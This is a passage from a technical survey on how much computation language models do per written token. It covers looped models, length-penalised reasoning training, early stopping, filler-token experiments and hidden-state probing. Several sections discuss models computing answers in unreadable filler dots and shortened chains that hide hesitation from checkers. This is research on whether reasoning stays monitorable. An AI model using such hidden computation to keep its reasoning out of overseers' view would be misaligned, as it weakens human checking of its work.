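Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, measured how many loops eight looped models took to settle on each token of their answers. In six of them, including the Ouro models, the top-ranked token after the first loop was already the final choice for 76 to 89 per cent of the tokens. In Huginn, the first loop settled 33 per cent of the tokens, and settling 90 per cent took 8 to 11 of the 16 loops. Problem difficulty had almost no effect on how often a model's top-ranked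 token changed. The average number of changes differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest levels of MATH.

The later loops matter more than these figures might suggest. The smaller reasoning-tuned Ouro solves 2.2 per cent of OlympiadBench with one loop and 71.6 per cent with four. If the first loop gets 85 per cent of the tokens right, it still gets 150 wrong in a 1,000-token solution, and one wrong number can make everything after it wrong. Olszowiec and colleagues also tested the first loop on text that the full model had already written, so its early mistakes could not cause later ones.

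Some of the computation looks avoidable. In tests that ran Ouro for six loops, the exit gate signalled to stop 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the choice of token was final. To save that work safely, a gate would have to detect the minority of tokens that later loops will change.

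## Training models to write shorter chains of thought

Training with a length penalty teaches a model to reach its answers in fewer written tokens. Many experiments use the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, open models that learned to reason from the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. These models often write 10,000 tokens or more on a competition problem. After training with a length penalty, they can write about half as much and answer just as accurately.

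If a model stays accurate after it is trained to write shorter chains of thought, the removed text may have contributed little to its answers, so the old token counts overstated the useful computation. Or the model may have learned to do more useful computation in each remaining forward pass, so the new counts understate it. We can't tell which explanation is right from accuracy and length alone.

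### Reinforcement learning on correct answers

This kind of training needs questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems. The model writes a group of answers to each question, often 8 or 16. The program gives a reward of 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each wrong one. GRPO, a widely used method, then compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

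The result is the answer's advantage. Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It therefore treats a crucial step and a pointless repetition in the same answer the same way. If all the answers in a group are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, even if one answer is ten times as long as another.

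### Three ways to charge for length

A length penalty makes the reward depend on the number of tokens as well. The simplest version is a flat charge per token. Xie and colleagues used one to train their model that compresses parts of its reasoning into vectors. A correct answer with $T$ written reasoning tokens earns

$$r = \alpha - \beta T$$

and a wrong answer earns nothing. The charge per token is the same for every question, so a correct answer to a hard problem earns less simply because the problem needs more steps.

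A relative penalty compares each answer with other correct answers to the same question. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, take the median length of the correct answers, $L_{\text{med}}$, and charge any answer of length $L$ above it

$$P = \lambda\,\frac{L - L_{\text{med}}}{L_{\text{med}}}$$

Harder questions usually have longer correct answers, so they get a larger allowance.

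The prompt can also state a target length. L1, a method by Aggarwal and Welleck, does this with what they call length-controlled policy optimisation (LCPO). If the prompt asks for $n^*$ tokens, the reward is

$$r = c - \beta\,|L - n^*|$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This version, L1-Exact, penalises answers that are too short as well as those that are too long. L1-Max treats the target as an upper limit instead.

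### Which of four answers gets reinforced

Suppose a model answers one question four times. Answers A, B and C are correct and take 600, 1,000 and 1,500 tokens. Answer D is wrong and takes 300. Let $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.0004$ and $\lambda = 1$, with a target of 1,000 tokens.

With the flat charge, the rewards are 0.76, 0.60, 0.40 and 0, which average 0.44. The relative penalty uses the median correct length, which is 1,000, so C loses 0.5, leaving a reward of 0.5. The table shows each reward minus the group average. GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation, which changes the size of these numbers but not their sign.

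| Answer | Correctness only | Flat charge | Relative penalty | Target of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, 600 tokens | +0.25 | +0.32 | +0.38 | +0.25 |
| B: correct, 1,000 tokens | +0.25 | +0.16 | +0.38 | +0.41 |
| C: correct, 1,500 tokens | +0.25 | −0.04 | −0.13 | +0.21 |
| D: wrong, 300 tokens | −0.75 | −0.44 | −0.63 | −0.87 |

The flat penalty favours A, the target favours B, and the relative penalty favours A and B equally. With the flat penalty or the target, training makes C less likely even though it is correct. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) argues that such cases push training in the wrong direction and lower accuracy. Its method raises the advantage of an answer like C to the smallest positive value in its group.

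### Shorter answers at equal accuracy

Reinforcement learning can raise accuracy without a length penalty, so comparing a penalised model with the original mixes the effect of the penalty with that of the rest of the training. Tan and colleagues also trained a version of the 7-billion-parameter model with plain GRPO. Across four maths benchmarks, the original model averaged 69.3 per cent accuracy with 7,591 tokens per answer. Plain GRPO raised accuracy to 71.3 per cent with 7,263 tokens, and their method reached 71.1 per cent with 4,656. Their method therefore used 36 per cent fewer tokens than plain GRPO, with accuracy 0.2 points lower.

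The average combines losses on hard questions with gains on easier ones. The shorter answers scored 2.3 and 2.8 points lower than plain GRPO on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, but higher on the two easier benchmarks. Tan and colleagues suggest that training for short answers may remove steps that hard problems need.

The effect on accuracy also depends on which text the penalty targets. Li and colleagues' method, SWAP, divides an answer into steps of about 350 tokens and measures how much each step raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer. It puts most of the penalty on the steps that raise this probability least. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with SWAP averaged 53.4 per cent on five maths benchmarks, using 3,486 tokens per answer. Spreading the same penalty evenly over the steps gave the same accuracy but used 4,676 tokens. The original model scored 47.7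 per cent with 9,775 tokens.

Length targets did worse in Li and colleagues' comparison. On the 7-billion-parameter model, both versions of L1 averaged 59.0 per cent with about 3,260 tokens, while the original model averaged 64.2 per cent with 8,283. SWAP reached 66.8 per cent but used 4,072 tokens, so part of its lead over L1 may come from L1's tighter limits.

### When the penalty is too strong

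*ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the strength of a penalty directly. It records the shortest correct answer the model has found so far for each training question. A correct answer earns the full reward of 1 if it is at most 10 per cent longer than that record. A longer correct answer earns a smaller reward, and a wrong one earns nothing. The target for a question tightens only after the model finds a shorter correct answer to it.

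These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with the average number of tokens in brackets:

| Reward for a long correct answer | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.9% (12,019) | 81.0% (4,636) |
| 0.7 | 35.8% (7,557) | 84.8% (2,343) |
| 0.5 | 28.8% (5,350) | 82.2% (1,417) |
| 0.3 | 16.9% (2,781) | 70.4% (651) |
| 0 | 7.9% (1,510) | 43.6% (314) |

The model could drop more than half the text without losing accuracy, but accuracy fell steeply after that. The last row doesn't show exactly how much the missing text had contributed to accuracy, because the training itself had changed. A long correct answer received a reward of 0, no more than a wrong one, so on questions where the model rarely found a short solution, most of its correct answers received no reward.

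The table also shows why accuracy per token is a poor measure of efficiency. Bian and colleagues divide percentage accuracy by thousands of tokens and call the result "intelligence per token". Its average over five benchmarks was 7.2 for the original model, 23.3 for the model trained with a reward of 0.5, and 61.4 for the model trained with a reward of 0, which failed most of the questions.

Bian and colleagues shortened answers most with a stronger model, Qwen3-8B. On MATH500, its answers shrank from 5,315 to 756 tokens, while its accuracy rose from 93.0 to 94.2 per cent. On AIME 2024, they shrank from 11,904 to 4,581 tokens and accuracy rose from 61.7 to 65.6 per cent. Bian and colleagues leave a comparison with the same amount of reinforcement learning but no length pressure to future work, so it isn't clear how much of these accuracy gains comes from shorter reasoning.

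### Easy questions, hard questions and model size

A penalty can be gentler on hard questions by design. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, give a correct answer of $L$ tokens the reward

$$r = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{L^{\gamma}}$$

With $\alpha = 4$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, an answer of 300 tokens earns 0.068 more than one of 600, but an answer of 7,000 tokens earns only 0.008 more than one of 10,000. There is therefore almost no pressure to shorten long answers, while correctness is still worth at least 1.

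This only works if the training method doesn't amplify such small differences in reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which turns small differences into large advantages when all the answers in the group are correct. Ling and colleagues tried GRPO and found that answers shortened so quickly that the model optimized for brevity instead of accuracy. They switched to a method without this division.

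They trained on GSM8K questions only and then tested on harder ones as well. Each penalised row uses a single penalty setting, and the brackets again show tokens:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, original | 76.5% (720) | 82.9% (5,446) | 27.7% (15,643) |
| 1.5B, penalised | 86.3% (411) | 81.9% (3,350) | 33.7% (13,327) |
| 7B, original | 92.6% (1,629) | 92.4% (4,141) | 54.7% (12,816) |
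| 7B, penalised | 90.1% (218) | 91.3% (1,906) | 55.7% (9,058) |

Both models shortened their answers most on GSM8K and least on AIME. On GSM8K, the larger model's answers became 87 per cent shorter and the smaller model's 43 per cent shorter. Ling and colleagues think this is because school maths is so easy for the larger model that it can do without nearly all of its reasoning. With a stronger penalty ($\alpha = 10$), the larger model's answers on MATH500 shrank to 816 tokens and its accuracy fell sharply, to 78.9 per cent.

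Bian and colleagues found the same pattern within MATH500, whose problems have five levels of difficulty. Their method shortened answers by 80 per cent at the easiest level and 65 per cent at the hardest. Answers with the same token count can therefore contain very different amounts of unnecessary text, depending on the question and the model.

### Stopping before the chain ends

Researchers can also look for dispensable text by interrupting an unmodified model and asking for its answer. They often find that the model already gives the answer it would give at the end. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) describes a measure called outcome efficiency, the share of a response's tokens written by the time the model first reaches the correct result. If a model finds the result after 900 tokens and then checks it for another 2,100, its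 outcome efficiency is 30 per cent. The measure is based on the observation that the first attempt within a chain is usually correct and later attempts add little accuracy.

However, the model generates its reasoning without being told which of its first attempts are correct. Checking a correct result looks wasteful afterwards, but the same habit can catch a mistake on another question. A test of how early stopping affects accuracy therefore has to use a stopping rule that doesn't depend on the correct answer.

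Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, tested such rules on three reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and four sets of maths problems. After each paragraph of reasoning, their software prompts the model for a final answer. It then computes a stability score $s_t$ that rises as the model repeats the same answer, up to eight times in a row. A running total starts at 1 and is multiplied at each paragraph by

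$$1 + \lambda_t\,(s_t - e_t)$$

where $e_t$ is a slow-moving average of past scores and $\lambda_t$, between 0 and 0.5, depends on how the score has behaved so far. The total grows when the answer is more stable than it has recently been. If the user chooses a significance level of 0.1, reasoning stops when the total reaches 10. Were there no upward drift in the signal, this would happen at most 10 per cent of the time. The guarantee covers only false alarms about the signal, and a model can repeat a wrong answer very consistently.

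When the models reasoned to the end, their average accuracy was 72.6 per cent. It fell to 69.0 per cent when the stopping rule could use at most 80 per cent of the tokens, and to 56.7 per cent with a limit of 50 per cent. These limits include the tokens for the intermediate answers. If the second half of every chain contributed nothing to the answer, a perfect rule could have stopped at the halfway point without losing accuracy.

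The loss of 16 points probably overstates how much the second half contributes, because the rule sometimes stops at the wrong moment and the intermediate answers use up part of the budget. Lee and colleagues also found that on some MATH500 problems, Qwen3-8B had a correct answer when the rule stopped it but would have ended with a wrong one if it had continued. Still, the result suggests that long chains contain both useful and unnecessary text, and that it is hard to separate the two while the model is writing.

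### Did the removed text do any work?

Under either explanation, total computation falls with the number of tokens. By the $2N$ rule, SWAP reduced the 1.5-billion-parameter model's work per answer from about $2.9 \times 10^{13}$ operations to $1.0 \times 10^{13}$. The explanations differ on how much of the original arithmetic contributed to the answer.

On easy questions, much of the reasoning text clearly wasn't needed to reach the answer. In one of Ling and colleagues' examples, two friends want to raise $200 and have earned $83 and $91. The original model adds the earnings and subtracts the total from 200 in its reasoning, then repeats both calculations in its answer, using 265 tokens in all. After training, it writes each calculation once and uses 54 tokens. Scores on GSM8K also suggest that much of the text was unnecessary. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 92.6 per cent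 with 1,629 tokens, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size that doesn't write long reasoning, scored 91.4 per cent with 298.

Bian and colleagues also counted words that often mark hesitation or a change of course, such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". Their training removed 79 per cent of these words and 63 per cent of the reasoning steps, so hesitation became rarer even relative to the length of the text. Tan and colleagues found in early experiments that about 10 per cent of their model's answers were abnormally long because of repetition. Eliminating such answers lowers the average length without removing any useful reasoning.

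The model also seems to have been able to write short solutions before training made them typical. In a preliminary run, Bian and colleagues tracked the shortest correct answer the model had found for each question. After about 55 training steps, these shortest answers averaged around 1,000 tokens, while the model's typical answer still took 6,300. The penalty may therefore mostly select a style of solution the model could already produce. But this comparison favours short answers, because it uses the shortest correct answer from several attempts, and some of those answers may be lucky guesses.

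There is less evidence that the computation moved into the remaining forward passes. This can happen in principle, since the parity model learned to do without its written chain. But when Hao and colleagues removed GPT-2's written steps in stages without replacing them, the model kept only about a fifth of the accuracy gain from written reasoning on GSM8K.

Results are similar for chains that are already short. Xie and colleagues tested TokenSkip, a method that fine-tunes a model on chains with the less important tokens removed. It shortened Qwen3-4B's reasoning on GSM8K from 85 to 45 tokens, and accuracy fell from 82.2 to 74.3 per cent. On MultiArith, an easier set of word problems, halving a 41-token chain lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. On the harder questions, the remaining forward passes evidently didn't make up for everything lost by removing tokens.

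Li and colleagues measured how much individual steps progressed towards the correct answer. Before training, only 4 per cent of steps produced a gain above 0.5, and longer chains had a smaller share of such steps. After SWAP training, the distribution shifted towards positive gains. Either deleting idle steps or doing more work in each step would produce this shift. A low score also doesn't prove that a step was idle, because ruling out a wrong approach may be necessary for finding the right one even if the probability of the correct answer doesn't change for a while.

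A more direct test would measure how often a model answers correctly with no written reasoning, before and after training with a length penalty. If the work had moved inside the forward passes, this accuracy should rise. The test would also need a model trained by the same reinforcement learning without the penalty, in case the reinforcement learning alone improves immediate answers. Zhu and Li note that models trained by reinforcement learning often reason even when told not to, so asking for a direct answer may not be enough. The software would have to close the reasoning block so that the answer begins immediately.

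Ling and colleagues report a similar measure, which is how often their 7-billion-parameter model used a separate thinking block after training. It did so on only 26 of 1,319 GSM8K questions, 162 of 500 MATH500 questions and all 30 AIME questions. This isn't equivalent to the test, because many answers without a thinking block can still contain written steps, as the 54-token example does. SWAP comes closer, because it calculates the probability of the correct answer with no reasoning as the baseline for its step scores. Tracking that probability during training would show whether immediate answers improve.

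Researchers could also run the original model on the shortened chains and measure the probability it assigns to each next step. If the probabilities are about the same as the trained model's, the original model could already get from each step to the next without the omitted text, and training only taught it to leave that text out. If they are much lower, the trained model has probably learned to do more computation between written steps, although a change in writing style would also lower them. Measures of computation inside the layers, such as the deep-thinking ratio (the share of tokens whose prediction settles only in the later layers), could help distinguish these two explanations.

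Until such comparisons separate the two effects, the removal of idle text is the better explanation for most of the saving on easy questions. The cause is less clear for the hardest questions. The drop in AIME scores that Tan and colleagues report suggests that some of the removed text was useful, and that any extra work done in the forward passes did not fully replace it.

### What remains for a reader

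A shorter chain can be easier to follow. The 54-token answer about the two friends contains both calculations and leaves out only the repetition. But deleting individual words can make a chain harder to follow. Ling and colleagues say that TokenSkip often drops conjunctions and makes the text less coherent, even though the model can still use it to reach an answer.

Removing hesitation is harder to judge. Bian and colleagues regard most of the missing "waits" and "buts" as unnecessary hedging, but someone checking the reasoning might use these words to find where the model tried another approach or nearly made a mistake. Without them, a chain of thought can also look more certain than the process that produced it.

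SWAP protects steps that raise the model's probability of the correct answer, but these may not be the steps a reader needs. For example, a sentence explaining why a formula applies may not raise that probability if the model would have used the formula anyway. None of the rewards described here includes a term for clarity, so any benefit to readers is a side effect. Researchers could measure that benefit by planting errors in long and shortened chains and comparing how often readers find them.

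## Filler tests on large models that were never trained for it

Pfau and colleagues' small models learned to use dots only after special training. Researchers have since tested filler on finished large models by placing it between the question and the answer and having the models answer without writing out their reasoning. As far as anyone has reported, these models were never trained to use filler, so if it helps them, they must have picked up the ability from their general training.

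### How the test works

The prompt consists of a question, some filler and the word "Answer:", with instructions to reply with the answer alone. If the model normally reasons at length, the researcher also inserts an empty reasoning block so that the answer has to come next. The researcher varies the number of filler items, $k$, and compares accuracy with accuracy at $k = 0$ on the same questions.

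The questions need at least one intermediate result, or there would be nothing for the model to work out at the filler. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks used four kinds:

- One-fact addition asks, for example, for the atomic number of silicon plus 62.
- Two-fact addition asks for a sum such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon.
- Letter questions ask for something like the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. The model has to find "Chandigarh" before it can answer "h".
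- Systems of equations use invented variable names. A prompt might set bec to 50, define cad as 2bec − 21, add some irrelevant variables and ask for 2cad − 29. The model has to get from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and finally 129.

For one-fact addition, the researchers first asked the model for each fact by itself and dropped those it didn't reliably get right. Most remaining mistakes should therefore come from misusing the fact rather than lacking it. Each prompt also contained five solved examples with the same kind of filler, which demonstrated the format.

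### No benefit in 2023

The early tests were meant to find out whether a chain of thought improves answers because of what the words say, or only because it gives the model more tokens to process. If dots worked as well as words, the second explanation would be right. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning with dots and found that the dots didn't help. Sachan ran similar tests in the same year. According to Pfau and colleagues, the two studies together found that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler on common question-answering and maths benchmarks than when they answered directly.

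This was good evidence that the words mattered for those models, but much weaker evidence about transformers in general. Pfau and colleagues warned in 2024 against extending it to larger models.

### Gains in large open models

Brauer and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with a trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for any one token. They also tested Kimi K2.5, a later version that Moonshot trained to reason in writing. The table shows accuracy without filler and with the best filler the researchers report:

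| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | 54% → 72% | – | – |
| Two-fact addition | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% | 39% → 48% |
| Letter questions | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | – |
| Systems of equations | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% | 31% → 46% |

The researchers gave Kimi K2 equations with smaller numbers than DeepSeek V3's because it did so badly on the original version. Its score of 36.4 per cent would probably be lower on DeepSeek V3's questions.

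Picking the best filler for each row inflates the results a little, but it can't account for a gain of 30 points. On the equations, every filler length tested improved both models' accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

DeepSeek V3's gain on two-fact addition is much less impressive. Counting filler turned a wrong answer into a right one on 135 of the 1,500 questions (9 per cent). The net gain was only about 3 points, so filler must also have turned many right answers into wrong ones, cancelling out most of the changes. That gain is still too large to be chance.

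### Three-hop questions in closed models

Filler also helps some closed models. Brauer and colleagues cite tests by Ryan Greenblatt, who found gains in Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions that chain facts. In a post for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, he gives the example of asking which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Each fact in the chain is a hop, so this is a two-hop question.

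Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions rose from 18 to 34 per cent with filler that counted from 1 to 300. Models differ widely on these questions. Claude Opus 4 got 7 per cent of the three-hop questions right, and it did better on the question set than the newer Opus 4.5.

Experimenters who test a closed model have to trust the provider's report that it wrote no hidden reasoning tokens. If they run an open model on their own machines, they can check this directly.

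### Changing the filler

Brauer and colleagues found that filler placed before the question didn't help at all. This is what we would expect if filler helps by giving the model room to work on the question. Each position can attend only to earlier ones, so the hidden states of filler that precedes the question can't depend on it. Moving the filler from after the question to before it keeps the token count the same and the amount of arithmetic about the same, but the model can no longer use the extra arithmetic to work on the problem.

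The kind of filler matters less. Dots, counting and the alphabet gave similar gains on one-fact addition. Scrambled numbers or letters also helped, but accuracy levelled off about 10 points lower, so the gain doesn't depend only on the number of extra positions. Perhaps the model uses some computation to look for a pattern in the scrambled text, or handles such an unusual prompt less well.

Across the tasks, gains levelled off as the filler got longer, and very long filler made the answers worse. On one-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 was most accurate with 100 to 500 filler items.

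Size isn't enough for a model to benefit from filler either. With filler, a 480-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 improved from 43 to 47 per cent on the letter questions and not at all on addition. It isn't clear what DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 learned in training that this model didn't.

### Filler that the model writes itself

In the tests described so far, the researchers supplied the filler. Brauer and colleagues also had Kimi K2.5 write it. They gave the model solved examples to imitate and told it not to reason in words. The model followed the format in 927 of 1,300 attempts at the equations. Most of the failures were answers without any dots, and only about 1 per cent contained written reasoning.

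Among the attempts that followed the format, accuracy was 28.7 per cent without filler, 39.2 per cent with 25 dots and 45.8 per cent with 25 counting tokens. Excluding the other attempts could distort the comparison somewhat if the model skipped the filler more often on certain questions. Still, the gain from counting is about the same as with typed filler.

This result matters for anyone who reads a model's output because a model could in principle write its own filler in ordinary use, whereas typed filler is added by experimenters. The test doesn't show that this happens in ordinary use, since Kimi K2.5 wrote dots because the prompt asked for them.

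### Smaller models and longer filler

*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, by Jang, Yang and Augenstein, covers smaller open models and standard multiple-choice tests. The researchers tried six kinds of filler, including spaces, new lines, dots and dashes, in amounts from 16 to 8,192, and gave no solved examples. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters directly after "Answer:", so it had no opportunity to reason in text.

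These are the results on MMLU with spaces as filler:

| Spaces | SmolLM2 1.7B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.6% | 60.0% | 65.0% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| 64 | 43.9% | 57.0% | 67.0% | 78.2% | 82.7% |
| 256 | 43.7% | 57.8% | 67.1% | 77.6% | 82.6% |
| 1,024 | – | – | 64.4% | 78.7% | 82.0% |
| 2,048 | – | – | 32.5% | 78.2% | 45.9% |
| 4,096 | – | – | 27.5% | 48.7% | 27.3% |

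With thousands of spaces added, the models did little or no better than guessing, which would score 25 per cent on four options. Qwen2.5 14B kept its accuracy the longest as spaces were added.

The largest gain in the study was 12.4 points, for SmolLM2, the smallest model. Jang and colleagues conclude that small models benefit most because the extra positions make up for their limited capacity. The table only partly supports this. Gemma, the second smallest, lost accuracy on MMLU with every number of spaces they tried, while the larger Llama gained about 2 points. The 12.4 points are also the best result from many combinations of model, filler and length, so the figure partly reflects luck.

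Different fillers also had very different effects. More than 64 padding tokens, which software uses to bring texts to equal length, severely reduced the performance of every model except Llama, for which the software used the end-of-text token instead. Accuracy on maths problems also fell sharply when the filler came after "Answer:" instead of before it, because a model that has just read a row of spaces tends to predict another space.

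Filler began to help OLMo-2 13B only late in pretraining, but the benefit lasted through the next stage of training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. In every saved version from that stage, accuracy on the science questions was about 1 point higher with 64 newlines than without them.

These gains are much smaller than the 30 points that DeepSeek V3 gained on equations, probably in large part because the tasks differ. Many MMLU questions ask for a single fact, and filler can't help a model work out a fact it doesn't know. Qwen2.5 32B also had little room to improve on the science questions, where it scored 95.2 per cent without filler.

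### Repeating the prompt

A second copy of the question also adds tokens without adding information. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek with the whole prompt repeated in a single input. When the models were asked not to reason, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never significantly lowered it. The threshold for significance was fairly loose (p < 0.1), but chance would not produce 47 significant improvements and no significant declines.

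Repetition probably helps, again, because a position can't attend to later ones. If the answer options come before the question, the model processes them without any information from the question. When the prompt is repeated, the options in the second copy can attend to the question in the first. Repetition did help more when the options came first. The effect was largest on a task Leviathan and colleagues designed to show it, in which the model reads 50 names and then gives the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21 to 97 per cent.

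When the researchers asked the models to think step by step, repetition made almost no difference, with five wins, one loss and 22 ties. They point out that written reasoning often starts by restating the question anyway, so this restatement, described earlier as idle text, may sometimes be useful to the model.

Repeating only part of the prompt may not be enough to improve performance. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating just the question neither helped nor harmed performance on three question-answering datasets. If a long passage comes before the question, the model processes the passage without having seen the question, and repeating only the question doesn't change that.

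Leviathan and colleagues also padded their prompts with dots to the same length as the repeated version, but this did not improve accuracy. Their seven models included DeepSeek V3, which gained a lot from dots in Brauer and colleagues' tests. At least two differences could explain the conflict. Leviathan and colleagues mostly used standard benchmarks, where the model may have less to work out between question and answer. They also told the models that the dots were irrelevant and should be ignored, while Brauer and colleagues provided five examples in which an answer followed the filler. A test that combined one group's questions with the other's prompt would show which difference matters.

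### What the token count records

Filler in the prompt adds computation but no output tokens. By the $2N$ rule, 100 dots after the question add about $7.4 \times 10^{12}$ operations for DeepSeek V3. The five solved examples also contain 100 dots each, which brings the total to about $4.4 \times 10^{13}$ unless the software can reuse a KV cache for the examples. The model still writes only a short answer with no reasoning, so the added computation is reflected in a count of input tokens but not of output tokens.

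When Kimi K2.5 writes 25 dots itself, they add 25 tokens to the output count, while dots supplied to it add none, even though they provide the same kind of help. In either case, you can't tell from the count whether the model used the dots.

Repeating the prompt doubles the number of input tokens, but Leviathan and colleagues found that the answers didn't get longer. Because the hardware processes the whole prompt in parallel, the response time didn't increase either, except for very long prompts to Anthropic's models.

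### Other explanations for the gains

A change to a prompt can affect accuracy for reasons unrelated to extra computation. For example, a row of dots might make the prompt look more like a puzzle book with reliable answers. The prompts with filler also included a sentence announcing it, so their instructions differed from those in the prompts without filler.

This probably explains some of the variation between fillers, but not the main result. Filler looks just as odd before the question as after it, but it helps only when it comes after. Brauer and colleagues also point out that every condition had the same five-example structure, while accuracy changed with the length, position and type of filler. If the prompt merely primed the model to perform better, 10 dots should work about as well as 100.

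Another possibility is that filler mainly lets the model take in the question better, as a second copy of the prompt does, which is harder to separate from extra computation. In the equations task, the definitions come before the question specifies which variable to find. Without filler, only the few tokens between the end of the question and the answer can use both pieces of information. Adding 100 dots gives the model 100 more positions where both are available. Attending to the question again may be the first step of a calculation at those positions, so the two explanations can both be true.

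Filler helps with equations even though each step needs the result of the previous one and filler adds no serial depth. The chain of steps is short, and DeepSeek V3, which has 61 layers, solved 31 per cent of the systems without filler, so a single pass evidently has enough depth for at least some of them. The model seems to lack a reliable way of getting through the steps, and more positions can help with that.

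Researchers can't tell from accuracy alone how the dots help. In the example with bec and cad, the model might compute 79 at one of the dots and read it from there when it answers. It might instead use the dots only to collect the relevant definitions, and do all the arithmetic at the final position. Or it might attempt the whole calculation at many dots and combine the results, so that occasional errors matter less. With any of these methods, accuracy could rise with the number of dots and then level off, and none of them would work if the dots came before the question. To tell the methods apart, researchers have to look for the 79 in the hidden states.

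## What the hidden states at filler positions contain

If DeepSeek V3 computes the 79 at one of the dots, the hidden states there should contain a trace of it. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer and colleagues looked for these traces in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Both models are open, so anyone with enough hardware can record their hidden states. The researchers used versions with most parameters rounded to 4 bits so that they would fit on a single machine, after checking that filler still helped these versions.

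### Where the answer position gets its information

In each layer, attention gives every earlier position a weight, and the weights add up to 100 per cent. Brauer and colleagues measured these weights in DeepSeek V3 at the position where the answer is due, using one-fact additions.

With or without filler, 70 to 90 per cent of the attention weight goes to the instructions and the five solved examples. Without filler, the question's share peaks at 15.8 per cent in layer 40. With filler, the question's share falls to 3 or 4 per cent in that layer, while the filler gets 13 per cent with 10 dots and 18 per cent with 100. The filler positions give 5 to 12 per cent of their own attention to the question in the middle layers, and later dots also attend to earlier ones. Information can therefore pass from the question to the dots, and from the dots to the answer.

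These weights show that information could pass from the filler positions to the answer, but not what that information is. Language models also give a lot of attention to some positions that carry no useful information, called attention sinks, and the dots next to the answer might be attention sinks.

### Following one sum through the dots

The logit lens gives a first look at these hidden states by passing them through the model's output step. *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Bharadwaj, 2024) had already applied it to transformers trained with filler, and recovered the reasoning characters that the filler had replaced. DeepSeek V3 had no such training, so there was no known chain to recover. For that model, Brauer and colleagues looked only at number tokens and counted how often the top-ranked one matched a value needed for the answer.

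Suppose the question asks for the atomic number of tungsten (74) plus that of carbon (6). On questions like this, the first fact typically appears early in the filler region, the second appears later, and the sum appears just before the answer. These are the places where each value was easiest to read, over 244 questions with 10 dots that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly:

| Value | Position | Layer | Top number matches |
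|---|---|---|---|
| First fact (74) | the label "Filler:" before the dots | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second fact (6) | one of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum (80) | where the answer is due | 59 | 88.5% |

The 74 is easiest to read at the label "Filler:", rather than at any of the dots. The label comes after the question, so the model can use it as another filler position. The researchers found the same general pattern in Kimi K2, with counting filler and with 50 dots. Without filler, the sum is still easy to read at the answer position, but the two facts are harder to read and not clearly separated.

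When the model answers wrongly, the facts are usually still there but the sum is missing. This is expected at the answer position, where the model is about to output a different number, so the filler positions are more informative. Across all filler positions pooled together, the correct sum was among the two strongest numbers for 21.7 per cent of DeepSeek V3's correct answers and 2.0 per cent of its wrong ones. The two strongest numbers were both facts for 34.0 per cent of correct answers and 55.4 per cent of wrong ones. The facts are easier to find in wrong answers because the sum is usually not there to displace one of them. In most of these errors, the model seems to have retrieved both facts but failed to add them.

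Some of DeepSeek V3's mistakes on questions about capital cities, by contrast, probably happen because the model doesn't retrieve the city. The capital's name was among the top two decoded words for 58.3 per cent of its correct answers but only 47.9 per cent of its wrong ones.

Results from the logit lens can depend on the version used, as they did for Huginn. The lens assumes that intermediate layers represent a word in the same way as the last layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with a Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, they measure how a small change in a hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ affects the final-layer states at the same position and later ones, averaged over many texts:

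$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$ converts it to the last layer's format before the output step. Brauer and colleagues fitted such a lens to DeepSeek V3 and found all three values at the same positions and layers as with the logit lens. The two lenses' match rates were within 2 points of each other.

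### Swapping the dots between two questions

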